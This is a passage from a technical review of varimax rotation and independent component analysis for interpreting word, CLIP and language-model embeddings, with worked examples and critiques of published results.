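Kurtosis corresponds to G(u) = u⁴/4 and g(u) = u³. In the two-source example, let q₁ and q₂ be the weights that the current axis gives to the two sources. Step 2 turns these weights into 7q₁³ and 7q₂³. Cubing makes the smaller weight shrink much faster than the larger one. A search that starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 is 36.9° from the first source, and the next three iterations reduce that angle to 22.9°, 4.3° and 0.02°. For a source with negative kurtosis, the update also reverses the sign of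 w, but w and −w define the same axis. FastICA can therefore find flat sources as well as heavy-tailed ones. Unlike the gradient projection methods for varimax, it has no step size to tune. Like them, it gets stuck at exactly 45°, because the two weights are equal and stay equal.

One way to find several axes is to run the search repeatedly, each time removing the part of w that lies along the axes already found. Another is to update all the axes together and then replace them with the nearest orthogonal set, which is the same projection Jennrich's method uses. Updating the axes together treats all the components alike, whereas finding them one at a time makes later components depend on errors in earlier ones.

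The main weakness of kurtosis is its sensitivity to outliers. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, a single value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10⁴/10,000 = 1 to the estimated kurtosis, so one odd token can make an axis look interesting. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can be used to build a contrast function, including functions that are robust to outliers. The usual choice is G(u) = log cosh u, whose derivative is g(u) = tanh u. G behaves like u²/2 near zero and like |u| further out, so the same outlier adds less than 0.001 to the average of G.

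Log-cosh ranks the axes in the example in the same order as kurtosis. Its average is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.299 for the equal mixture and 0.247 for a single source. FastICA measures non-Gaussianity by the squared gap from the Gaussian value, so gaps above and below that value count equally. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses log-cosh on language-model activations, but the standard program often fails to converge on them even with this contrast function.

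### How varimax and ICA are related

On whitened data, varimax is a form of ICA with kurtosis as the contrast. Let kⱼ be the excess kurtosis of column j. Every column has mean 0 and mean square 1, so in the varimax formula the average fourth power is 3 + kⱼ and the squared average is 1. With m columns,

v = Σⱼ [ (3 + kⱼ) − 1 ] = Σⱼ kⱼ + 2m

The term 2m doesn't depend on the rotation, so maximising v means maximising the total excess kurtosis. In the two-source example, v is 18 on the source axes and 11 at 45°. Kaiser's criterion is 36 years older than Comon's paper, and Rohe and Zeng describe ICA as a partial rediscovery of the methods of factor analysis.

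The two methods can give different axes, most often because the analyst skips whitening, as Park and colleagues did. A centred column with variance σ² and excess kurtosis k contributes σ⁴(k + 2) to the varimax criterion, so a column with variance 4 counts sixteen times as much as one with variance 1 and the same kurtosis. A rotation can also increase the criterion just by concentrating variance in a few columns. If the data are Gaussian, with k = 0 in every direction, the criterion reduces to 2Σσⱼ⁴, which is largest at the principal axes. Unwhitened varimax is therefore a compromise between finding axes with heavy tails and finding axes with high variance. However, it preserves the cosines between word vectors, which whitening changes.

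Kaiser's row scaling also breaks the equivalence. Rohe and Zeng leave this step out and mention that Kaiser himself later suggested dropping it.

Even on whitened data, varimax and ICA can choose different axes, because varimax adds up the signed kurtosis values while ICA looks for large departures from Gaussian in either direction. Take the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), which PCA couldn't orient. On the axes through the points, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1. At 45°, each coordinate takes only two values, 2.12 and −2.12, and has an excess kurtosis of −2. Varimax therefore chooses the axes through the points, where every point has one zero coordinate, while ICA chooses the 45° axes, where the two coordinates are exactly independent. For the same reason, ICA can find the line between the two round clusters in Zhao and colleagues' example, whereas varimax rotates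 away from it.

This conflict over signs does not arise with heavy-tailed sources, but the choice of contrast can still affect the result. Varimax always uses fourth powers, which are sensitive to extreme values, whereas most ICA programs allow log-cosh, which is less sensitive to them.

### Reading and writing directions

The axes that ICA finds are at right angles in the whitened space, but usually not in the original space, because undoing the whitening stretches some directions more than others. Each component therefore has two directions in the original space. The writing direction is a column of A, and adding that column to a vector raises the component by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The reading direction is a row of A⁻¹, and the dot product of that row with a centred vector gives the component's value.

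Suppose two components have the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. Inverting the matrix gives the reading directions (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15). The first reading direction is 30° away from the first writing direction and at right angles to the second writing direction, which keeps the components separate. If we instead measured the first component by a dot product with its writing direction, a vector containing only one unit of the second component would score 0.5 on the first.

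In general, the writing direction equals the data's covariance matrix multiplied by the reading direction. The two point the same way only if the reading direction is a principal axis of the data. When all the variances are equal, every direction is a principal axis, but in an embedding with very unequal variances the angle between the two can be large. In an orthogonal varimax rotation the two directions are always the same, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose.

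Liu and Han use the reading directions to find the tokens on which a component is most active, and the writing directions to edit activations and compare components with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's decoder also writes into the activation space, so its directions are the natural counterpart to the columns of A. Liu and Han compute the writing directions with a pseudo-inverse, because the matrix of reading directions isn't square if the analyst has discarded some dimensions before the rotation.

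### Independence or sparsity?

Words' values on different components are unlikely to be fully independent, so it matters how ICA behaves when its main assumption fails. Neuroscientists, who use ICA to split functional brain scans (fMRI) into maps of activity, have argued about the same question. Each map gives a value to every small volume of the brain. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, pointed out that there is no physical reason for these maps to be independent. They argued that the two most popular programs, FastICA and InfoMax, work well on brain scans because the maps are sparse, with activity in only a small part of the brain.

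Their simulations mixed two images of 100 × 100 pixels, each with an active rectangle on a noisy background. In one test the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the image. When they overlapped in 3% of the image, which makes the two images independent, both programs failed to separate the images. When the rectangles didn't overlap, the images were not independent, but both programs separated them. The programs also separated images with smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5%, whatever the overlap.

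Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people while they watched two flashing wedges. In one condition, the wedges overlapped just enough to make the expected responses in the visual areas independent. This helped the programs only marginally, if at all. Including more of the brain in the analysis, which made the active regions a smaller share of the whole, usually helped more.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the programs failed because they were set up for sources whose distributions have a single peak and heavy tails. In ICA a source is the whole image, background included, so the medium-sized rectangles produced sources with two-humped distributions. Their excess kurtosis was only 0.26 and 0.09, close to the Gaussian value of 0. A more flexible ICA program separated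 independent sources of this kind at every rectangle size. It did better with rectangles covering about half the image, which produce sources that are neither sparse nor heavy-tailed, than with small ones.

Calhoun and colleagues also tried rectangles that covered most of the image, which count as the least sparse case under Daubechies and colleagues' definition. The excess kurtosis was 5.6, and FastICA and InfoMax gave their best results. This test is less decisive than it sounds, because when nearly every pixel is active, the rare pixels are those in the background. After ICA subtracts the mean, most values are fairly close to zero and a few are far away, which is sparse in the sense that matters here. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that measures of sparsity depend on where one puts zero.

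They also corrected a supposed example of ICA separating Gaussian sources. Daubechies and colleagues had used Gaussian distributions to draw points mostly along one of two lines, and credited ICA's success to sparsity. But each source was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3, so the identifiability theorem didn't rule out success.

The flexible program's results are good evidence that ICA doesn't need sparse sources. However, Calhoun and colleagues accept that FastICA and InfoMax can sometimes separate dependent sources, and say that researchers already knew this. The two-source example shows how it can happen. Each source is still non-zero 10% of the time, with random signs, but now we can choose how often they are non-zero together:

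| Share of a source's non-zero cases in which the other is also non-zero | Excess kurtosis on a source axis | Excess kurtosis at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 7 | 2 |
| 10% (independent) | 7 | 3.5 |
| 33% | 7 | 7 |
| 100% (always together) | 7 | 17 |

Sources that overlap less than independent ones stand out even more clearly, which fits the simulations with separate rectangles. Maximising kurtosis still selects the source axes until the overlap reaches one third, and beyond that it selects the 45° axes. In word vectors, FastICA could therefore find an axis for politics and an axis for countries even if a moderate number of words score high on both. Finding two such axes is thus not evidence that they are independent.

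## What varimax and its relatives found in word and image embeddings

Researchers had already rotated an older representation of text before Park and colleagues turned to word embeddings. Latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) described in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, starts from a table of terms and the documents they occur in. A singular value decomposition approximates this table as UDVᵀ, with about 100 orthogonal factors. As with principal components, the factors come out in order of size, which needn't match any topic. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

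(UDQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UDQQᵀVᵀ = UDVᵀ

so rotating the factors doesn't make the approximation any worse. Visinescu and Evangelopoulos (2014) devoted an empirical study, *Orthogonal rotations in latent semantic analysis*, to such rotations. A thesis from the University of North Texas, *Enhancing User Search Experience in Digital Libraries with Rotated Latent Semantic Indexing* (2015), used rotated factors to create topic labels for library items. In Rohe and Zeng's similar table of newspaper articles and words, varimax lined up the streaks of articles with the coordinate axes.

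### Rotated skip-gram and GloVe vectors

Park and colleagues trained two embeddings, GloVe and skip-gram, on a copy of the English Wikipedia with 1.7 billion tokens. Skip-gram is the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word. Both embeddings covered every word that occurred at least 50 times. The researchers rotated each embedding using four criteria, each in orthogonal and oblique form, which produced 16 rotated embeddings.

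They also included a rival method from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015). It learns a dictionary of 3,000 directions and rebuilds each 300-dimensional word vector as a weighted sum of them. The 3,000 weights, more than 90% of which are zero, become the word's new vector.

The original skip-gram vectors had a distance ratio of 1.258, and the original GloVe vectors 1.095. (The ratio compares an intruder's distance from an axis's top words with the distances among those words.) The sparse overcomplete vectors scored lower, at 1.089 and 1.050. The rotated vectors scored as follows:

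| Criterion | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

Every orthogonal rotation beat the original axes, although factor parsimony barely did. Quartimax and varimax were almost tied on skip-gram, as expected from varimax's tiny κ. Park and colleagues repeated the test on skip-gram vectors with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, and the rotated vectors again beat the originals.

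Rotation improved the word lists more visibly than the ratios. Park and colleagues picked five axes at random from the original embeddings and five from the embeddings rotated with orthogonal parsimax. They considered only one of the original five readable, and its top words were "score, two, best, three, four". After rotation, the top words on one axis were "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet", and those on another were "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter". Other axes covered neurons and receptors, Pennsylvania and nearby states, and grammatical words ("that, which, when, where, but").

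Orthogonal rotation did not change the scores for word similarity and analogies, which use only cosines. It can affect a classifier that treats coordinates separately, such as a random forest, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time, but the changes were small. Accuracy at sorting questions by type rose from 0.920 to 0.922, which is one more correct answer in a test of 500. Accuracy at telling baseball posts from hockey posts fell from 0.960 to 0.956, or about three posts out of 796.

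With oblique varimax, which does change cosines, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.422, while accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 0.652 to 0.624. The sparse overcomplete vectors scored 0.390 and 0.594 on these two tasks, but gave better results than any rotation when used to identify the structure of three-word noun phrases. Overall, rotation reduced performance little or not at all, and its benefit is that the axes are easier to interpret.

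### Two ends of an axis

The scores above use only the words with the highest positive values on each axis. The words at the negative end were about as coherent on average, with the two ends scoring 1.477 and 1.478 for orthogonal varimax. On any single axis, however, one end was usually clearer than the other. The correlation between the two ends' scores was −0.43 for varimax and −0.73 for parsimax.

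On one parsimax axis, the words at the negative end were "largest, oldest, longest, biggest, tallest", while those at the positive end were much less coherent ("were, hoc, recently, their, had"). A few axes had a coherent group of words at each end, but the two groups weren't opposites in meaning. One had "depends, depend, rely, focused, focuses" at one end and "on, upon, onto, again, until" at the other. Park and colleagues noticed that such words often follow each other in a sentence, as in "rely on".

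The clearer end of an axis tended to be the one with the larger values. Park and colleagues therefore chose, for each axis, the end whose top words had the larger average absolute value, and called the resulting score the selective distance ratio. It was 2.00 for orthogonal varimax and 2.44 for parsimax. Anyone reading a rotated embedding should probably do the same, since an axis that looks meaningless at one end may be interpretable at the other.

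The distance ratio is related to the size of the values, though. Suppose two word vectors of length 1 both have the value c on some axis. Their cosine is c² plus the dot product of the remaining parts, each of which has a squared length of 1 − c². The cosine is therefore at least c² − (1 − c²) = 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 when c is 0.9. So words with large values on the same end of an axis must be close together. This helps explain why the average absolute value of the top words had a correlation of about 0.85 with the distance ratio across varimax axes. Varimax is designed to find axes on which some words have very large values, and such axes tend to score well on the distance ratio. The words are close in the original embedding, but the ratio doesn't show whether a person would recognise what they have in common.

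### How much column complexity is too much

Park and colleagues also varied κ, the weight on column complexity, in the oblique rotations. The skip-gram results were fairly flat and then fell sharply:

| κ | Selective distance ratio | Share of f due to C if all entries were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.997 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 2.006 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1.810 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1.251 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.171 | 100% |

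The ratio stayed high while row complexity dominated the criterion. For GloVe, it fell earlier, from 1.434 at κ = 0.0001 to 1.104 at κ = 0.01. Word similarity hardly changed in either embedding. The drop in the ratio makes sense because column complexity is lowest when an axis has only one word with a non-zero value, whereas a readable axis needs several related words.

These runs also show roughly how noisy the scores are. Setting κ to 10⁻¹² instead of 0 hardly changes the criterion, yet the score went from 1.997 to 2.046 for skip-gram and from 1.442 to 1.379 for GloVe, presumably because the search ended at a different optimum or because the intruders were chosen at random. Differences of 0.05 are therefore too small to rank the criteria, so quartimax, varimax and parsimax can't be ranked on GloVe. Parsimax's lead of 0.12 over varimax on skip-gram is more likely to be real, but it comes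 from one embedding.

### What human judges found

Park and colleagues used no human judges because, they said, there were too many axes and methods to test. Human results from other studies suggest the opposite of what they found in their comparison with sparse overcomplete vectors.

Faruqui and colleagues gave three people the word intrusion test, with four top words per question, on the 25 axes with the highest variance from each of four embeddings. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test for *SPINE*, in which they paid online workers and took the majority vote of three people on each question. Accuracy rose from 23.0% for the original GloVe vectors to 28.2% for the sparse overcomplete ones, and from 26.1% to 41.8% for word2vec. Guessing would give 20%. These scores are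 much lower than Faruqui's, perhaps partly because the *SPINE* test used every original axis and a random sample of the sparse ones, not just those with the highest variance.

In both studies, people found the sparse vectors easier to read than the originals, but the sparse vectors scored lower on the distance ratio, probably because the ratio uses each representation's own distances. Two words that share few non-zero coordinates are nearly at right angles in the 3,000-dimensional space, even if their meanings are related. Distances among the top words then approach the distance to the intruder, so the ratio approaches 1 whether or not the top words make sense together.

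This undermines Park and colleagues' claim that rotated vectors are more interpretable than sparse overcomplete ones. Their comparison of orthogonal rotations with the original axes is much more reliable, because it uses the same distances throughout. The reliability of the oblique results is somewhere in between. Oblique rotation changes the distances as well as the word lists, so its lower scores don't necessarily mean the axes are worse.

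Subramanian and colleagues cited the rotation method but didn't include it in their test. Their own method, a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units, scored 68.4% on GloVe and 74.8% on word2vec, far above the other representations. A varimax score on the same scale would have been useful. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* later compared varimax with ICA, but again by distance ratio (1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA).

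### A measure that no rotation can improve

Zobnin's proof that no rotation can raise the total of his coherence measure is short. Let W hold the word vectors in its rows, each scaled to length 1. The score of axis k is

interpₖ(W) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

where i and j run over all the words. A pair of similar words adds to the score if both have large values of the same sign on the axis, and subtracts from it if their signs differ. This is a reasonable definition of a coherent axis.

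To see what a rotation does to it, write M for the d × d matrix WᵀW. The double sum is then the k-th diagonal entry of M². Rotating the vectors replaces W with WQ, so M becomes QᵀMQ, and its square becomes

(QᵀMQ)(QᵀMQ) = QᵀM²Q

because QQᵀ is the identity. The total score is the sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace. The trace of a product stays the same if we move the first matrix to the end, so

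tr(QᵀM²Q) = tr(M²QQᵀ) = tr(M²)

and Q drops out. One can also see this without matrices. Summing Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ over all axes gives the dot product of words i and j, so the total score is just the sum of all the squared dot products, which no rotation can change.

A rotation can still move the score from one axis to another. The score of an axis in direction q is qᵀM²q, which is highest when q is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. Choosing each later axis in the same way, at right angles to the earlier ones, gives the principal components of the uncentred data. The first few axes therefore score higher on Zobnin's measure under PCA than under other rotations, and the remaining axes together score lower.

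A small example shows how the distance ratio can still rise. Take four words whose vectors have length 1 and point at −10°, 10°, 80° and 100° from the horizontal. They form two tight pairs. For these words M is twice the identity, so every axis scores 4 on Zobnin's measure, whichever way we turn the axes. Now compute the distance ratio, with two top words per axis and each of the other two words as the intruder in turn:

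| Axis | Top two words | Zobnin's score | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | −10° and 10° | 4 | 16.6 |
| Vertical | 80° and 100° | 4 | 16.6 |
| Diagonal, at 45° | 10° and 80° | 4 | 0.8 |
| Diagonal, at 135° | 80° and 100° | 4 | 16.6 |

The average ratio is 8.7 on the diagonal axes and 16.6 on the other two. Rotation improves the first diagonal by putting two neighbours at the top instead of one word from each pair, and no other axis has to get worse.

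Zobnin's result is thus a property of his measure and doesn't limit what a reader can gain from rotation. The measure depends only on M, which holds the variances and covariances (up to centring), while varimax uses fourth powers, which are not in M. On whitened data M is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all axes get the same score, as in the example. The total is guaranteed to stay the same under rotation only when the scores are summed over the whole vocabulary. In his experiments Zobnin computed them from the top and bottom 50 words of each axis, so the total could change.

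### Rotating CLIP's image embeddings

Zhao and colleagues extended the method from words to images. Before rotating CLIP's embeddings, they used their randomisation test to check for preferred directions. They ran the test on U, the matrix from the singular value decomposition that has one row per image and columns of equal variance. They left out its first column, which mostly reflects the mean. They computed two statistics, the best varimax value and the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns.

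For photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, the varimax and kurtosis statistics both lay well outside the range of the randomised copies. For the images of pure noise, neither varimax nor kurtosis (p = 0.62) showed any sign of preferred axes, so CLIP does not produce preferred axes for every input. In a further control without CLIP, a matrix of 10,000 rows of Gaussian noise gave p-values of 0.55 for kurtosis and 0.60 for varimax.

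Zhao and colleagues then decomposed the embeddings into 50 components by rotating UD with varimax, which keeps the unequal variances that the test had removed. To name a component, they looked at the images with the highest scores and at the text descriptions whose CLIP embeddings pointed most strongly in the same direction. The top images for one component showed butterflies feeding on flowers, and those for another showed screws and similar objects. The corresponding unrotated components mixed furniture with animals, and screws with knitwear. They chose the butterfly component by hand and the other at random, so this comparison is weak evidence, although they also display the top images for 24 rotated components.

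Zhao and colleagues also report that their components reconstruct the embeddings more accurately than SpLiCE, a method that describes each image as a sparse mixture of words from a fixed list. Fifty unrotated components would reconstruct the embeddings equally well, so the improvement does not come from varimax. As in latent semantic analysis, the rotation cancels out when one multiplies the factors back together.

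Zhao and colleagues ran a more practical test, deleting components that represent misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier that relies on the background fails on the exceptions. They looked for components whose best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds, set these components to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and classified them with CLIP as usual. They did the same for hair colour in celebrity photos, where the misleading cue was glasses, and for animals photographed by automatic cameras, where the misleading cue was location.

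| | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from all 50 components | Misleading components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| Celebrity hair colour, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| Wild animals, accuracy | 6.2% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The Waterbirds improvement is large, and the middle column shows that it doesn't come from compressing the embeddings to 50 components. For hair colour, the worst group's result changed little. The wild animal result is weaker than it looks, because average recall over the 182 species was only 0.006, and a classifier that gave every photo the same label would get 1/182, or about 0.0055. The higher accuracy may just mean that the classifier now guesses a common species more often.

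Even for Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues didn't try deleting unrotated components selected by the same rule, so we don't know how much of the improvement is due to varimax. The improvement does show that some rotated components contain mostly background, since deleting them would otherwise have harmed the recognition of birds.

### Rotations fitted to labelled words

When the property of interest is already known, labelled examples can determine its axis directly. Densifier, introduced in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016), takes words labelled, for example, as positive or negative. It searches for an orthogonal matrix that puts words with different labels far apart on one chosen axis and words with the same label close together. On English news embeddings, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this axis and the labels of unseen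 words was 0.62 for both sentiment and concreteness, but only 0.36 for word frequency. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (Dufter and Schütze, 2019) replaced the distances with squared distances, which turns the search into an eigenvector problem with an exact solution. This version, DensRay, averaged 0.581 over eight tests, compared with 0.580 for Densifier and 0.618 for a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier. Dufter and Schütze also used DensRay to find and delete a gender axis, after which occupation names were more equally similar to "man" and "woman". Neither Densifier nor DensRay can reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

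Some recent work uses labels to find a small subspace and then uses varimax to choose axes within it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits features of time and place to the activations of a language model's layer 16, then rotates the top 5 time features and the top 32 place features to make them easier to interpret. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) examines the risk in this approach. Rotation does not change the predictive accuracy of the whole subspace, so a significant result for the subspace is not evidence for any single rotated axis. In a simulation based partly on the geometry of GloVe vectors, the researchers planted two predictors and rotated the two-dimensional subspace fitted to them. The second rotated axis matched the second predictor hardly better than a random direction would, but it still helped predict the outcome on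 new data.

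## What ICA found in word embeddings

Researchers applied ICA to counts of neighbouring words before word2vec existed. In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) counted how often each word in a vocabulary appeared next to each of the 1,000 or 2,000 most common words. They took the logarithm of each count plus one to keep very frequent words from dominating, then reduced the data with PCA, whitened it and ran FastICA.

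Their first experiment covered 100 words from the emails of a research mailing list on neural networks, with ten components. One component was strong for "can", "may" and "must", and another for possessive pronouns. Other words combined components. "Models" and "networks" had the same noun component as "model" and "network", plus a second one, while "psychology" and "neuroscience" had the noun component plus one for the sciences. Because there were only ten components for 100 words, some represented more than one kind of word. The adjective component also included "network" and "control", nouns that often stand before another noun.

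A second experiment used 10,000 words from a 22-million-word collection of Project Gutenberg books. Honkela and colleagues compared the components with 58 grammatical tags from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of tagged American English. For two tags, such as adjective and verb, they placed every word on a plane using its values x and y on two components. A word with only the first tag scored |x| − |y|, and a word with only the second scored |y| − |x|. A word with both tags scored its distance from the origin, and a word with neither scored minus that distance. They averaged these scores over all words, kept the best two components for each pair of tags, and averaged the results over all pairs of tags. ICA scored higher than singular value decomposition regardless of the number of components.

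This measure favours ICA for a reason unrelated to grammar. For most pairs of tags, most words have neither tag, so the score depends heavily on how close those words lie to the origin. The average distance from the origin is 1.25 for two independent Gaussian components with variance 1, but only 0.61 for two sources like those in the earlier example, which are zero 90% of the time. Sparse components would therefore score better even if they had nothing to do with the tags. The scatter plots for adjectives and verbs are more direct evidence. In them, the two groups line up with the axes much more clearly under ICA than under singular value decomposition.

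Honkela and colleagues found grammatical features because they counted only each word's immediate neighbours. Longer contexts, treated as unordered lists of words, obscure almost all grammatical information. Word2vec is usually trained on a wider window, and the components ICA finds in its embeddings mostly correspond to topics.

### Components with one readable end

In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) ran ICA on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. Their main corpus was the One Billion Word Benchmark, which is mostly news, and they also used 78 million tokens of fiction. An annotator examined both ends of each of the 512 news components, looking at the top 50 words for each end and the words for which that component was the largest.

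Only one end was meaningful for 378 components, both ends for 15, and neither end for 119. The subjects were typical of a newspaper, with 35 components for sports, 28 for numbers, 26 for countries and 13 for US states. Some components were very narrow, such as one for the surnames of people called David, including Copperfield, Archuleta and Beckham.

Park and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance between the ends of their rotated axes. This would make sense if a component records a property that words either have or lack, because words without the property would sit near zero, leaving no particular kind of word at the other end. In the news vectors, the readable end always had more of the words whose largest component was the one being examined. When neither end had at least 70% of those words, the component usually had no label.

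Musil and Mareček regard most of the unlabelled components as noise, since ICA returns as many components as requested. But at least one was not noise, because it grouped words from a single blogger's posts. This became clear only after a search of the training text. The corpus also affects which properties get their own component. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, one component had "feminist", "headmistress" and "abbess" at one end and men's first names at the other. In the news vectors, "man" and "woman" were both near the top of a component for people.

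For the word intrusion test, annotators saw four top words and an intruder for each of the 1,024 ends. In a preliminary run, one annotator found the intruder 46% of the time for ICA and 36% for the raw word2vec dimensions, compared with 20% for guessing. The test included all the unreadable ends, which lowered the ICA score. By the first annotator's labels, only 408 ends were readable. If success on the other 616 was luck, the 46% score implies about 86% on the readable ones. Three annotators later took the ICA test, and all three found the intruder for 211 ends, where guessing would give about 8.

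In the same pair's automated test, GPT-3.5 might have favoured certain positions in the list (position bias). Each intruder appeared in all five positions, so a model that always chose the first word would score exactly 20%.

ICA was less successful on vectors from BERT, an early transformer. Musil and Mareček made one fixed vector for each word piece by averaging BERT's vectors over all the piece's occurrences. Many components grouped pieces that began or ended with a particular letter. When Musil and Mareček then averaged the piece vectors to get vectors for whole words, most components grouped words that contained the same piece. The most non-Gaussian directions in these vectors came from the way BERT splits words.

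### Combining components

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* describes words as combinations of a few components. The researchers trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a corpus of 17 million words, ran FastICA with the log-cosh contrast, and chose each component's sign so that its longer tail was positive. They named each component after its top word. "Ferrari" has large values on [cars] and [italian], "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese], and "sushi" on [japanese] and [dishes]. No word has large values on both [dishes] and [cars].

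Musil and Mareček also looked for words that combine two components. They multiplied each word's values on the two, after flipping signs so that the interpretable end of each component was positive. In the fiction vectors, multiplying a component for sounds by one for animals gave "growl", "barking" and "purr", while sounds and doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak". In the news vectors, France and tennis gave the players Benneteau and Monfils, but China and Formula 1 gave "melamine" and "Vettel", the name of a German driver. A product can be large because one value is very large, even if the other is modest, so the top result need not have both properties.

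### What the gap between ICA and varimax measures

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* compares four sets of axes by distance ratio:

| Axes | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| ZCA (whitened, then turned back towards the original axes) | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

The paper's appendix shows that varimax rotated the whitened principal components, the same matrix that FastICA rotated, so whitening, which Park and colleagues had skipped, doesn't explain ICA's lead over varimax. Rotating whitened data is also why quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony all scored 1.26, the same as varimax. The comparison is fair, but varimax on whitened data is itself a form of ICA, with kurtosis as the contrast function.

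That leaves two likely explanations. One is the contrast function, since fourth powers give a few extreme words much more influence than log-cosh does. The sign of the kurtosis matters little here because it was positive for most components. The other is the quality of the search. FastICA's score rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.47 after 200, 1.52 after 1,000 and 1.55 after 10,000. The researchers call these differences very small, but the total rise of 0.13 is almost half the 0.29 gap between FastICA's last score and varimax's. If the varimax search stopped early, its score could have been off by a similar amount. Running FastICA with the kurtosis contrast on the same matrix would show which explanation matters more. We cannot infer from this result how ICA compares with varimax as Park and colleagues used it.

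The next experiment does include unwhitened vectors. For each word, the researchers kept the k components with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. They then tested the vectors on analogies, counting an answer as correct if it was among the ten nearest words, and on similarity, using the rank correlation with human ratings. With k = 10 the averages were:

| | Original axes or ZCA | PCA | Varimax family | ICA | All 300 components |
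|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies, whitened | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Analogies, unwhitened | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Similarity, whitened | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Similarity, unwhitened | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the unwhitened rows, "ICA" means the rotation that FastICA found on whitened data, applied to the principal components at their original scale. "Varimax family" means the best of the four criteria, each fitted directly to the unwhitened vectors. Without whitening, ICA's lead falls from 0.19 to 0.12 on analogies and from 0.09 to 0.05 on similarity, so Park and colleagues' decision not to whiten seems to have helped varimax. Whitening also lowers the scores of the complete vectors.

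Keeping only ten components per word (k = 10) preserves some relations far better than others. With whitened ICA vectors, accuracy on the capitals of well-known countries was 0.90, compared with 0.97 for all 300 components. Accuracy fell from 0.13 to 0.02 for turning adjectives into adverbs, and from 0.14 to 0.01 for opposites. On currencies, it rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Different words keep different components, so the vocabulary as a whole still needs many more than ten axes.

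### How independent the components are

Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, observed that the components ICA returns are often far from independent, and suggested using the remaining dependence to arrange them. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied a similar idea to skip-gram vectors. For each pair of components they computed

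E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²)

which is the average over all words of the product of the two squared values. Every component has variance 1, so the result is 1 if the two are independent. It is above 1 if words with large values on one component, positive or negative, tend to have large values on the other too. (A result of 1 doesn't prove independence, because other kinds of dependence can remain.)

The value was 1.93 for [dishes] and [beer], 2.00 for [greek] and [goddess], and 2.32 for [dna] and [acid]. It was 0.99 for [dishes] and a component whose top words were "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher". The high values came from words that belong to both components, such as "demeter" and "hephaestus" for the Greek pair and "ribose" for the chemical one.

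In the earlier example of two sources that are each non-zero 10% of the time, E(S₁²S₂²) is ten times the share of one source's non-zero cases in which the other is also non-zero. A value of 2 therefore means that this share is 20%. It would be 10% if the sources were independent, and kurtosis starts to favour the 45° axes when it reaches one third. ICA can therefore still find the right axes with this much dependence.

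Summed over all pairs of components, this measure of higher-order correlation equals the row complexity R of the Crawford-Ferguson family divided by the number of words. R plus the sum of the fourth powers is constant under rotation, so any rotation that raises total kurtosis lowers total higher-order correlation by the same amount. On whitened data, maximizing the varimax criterion therefore minimizes total higher-order correlation, and no rotation can reduce the correlation that remains at the true optimum.

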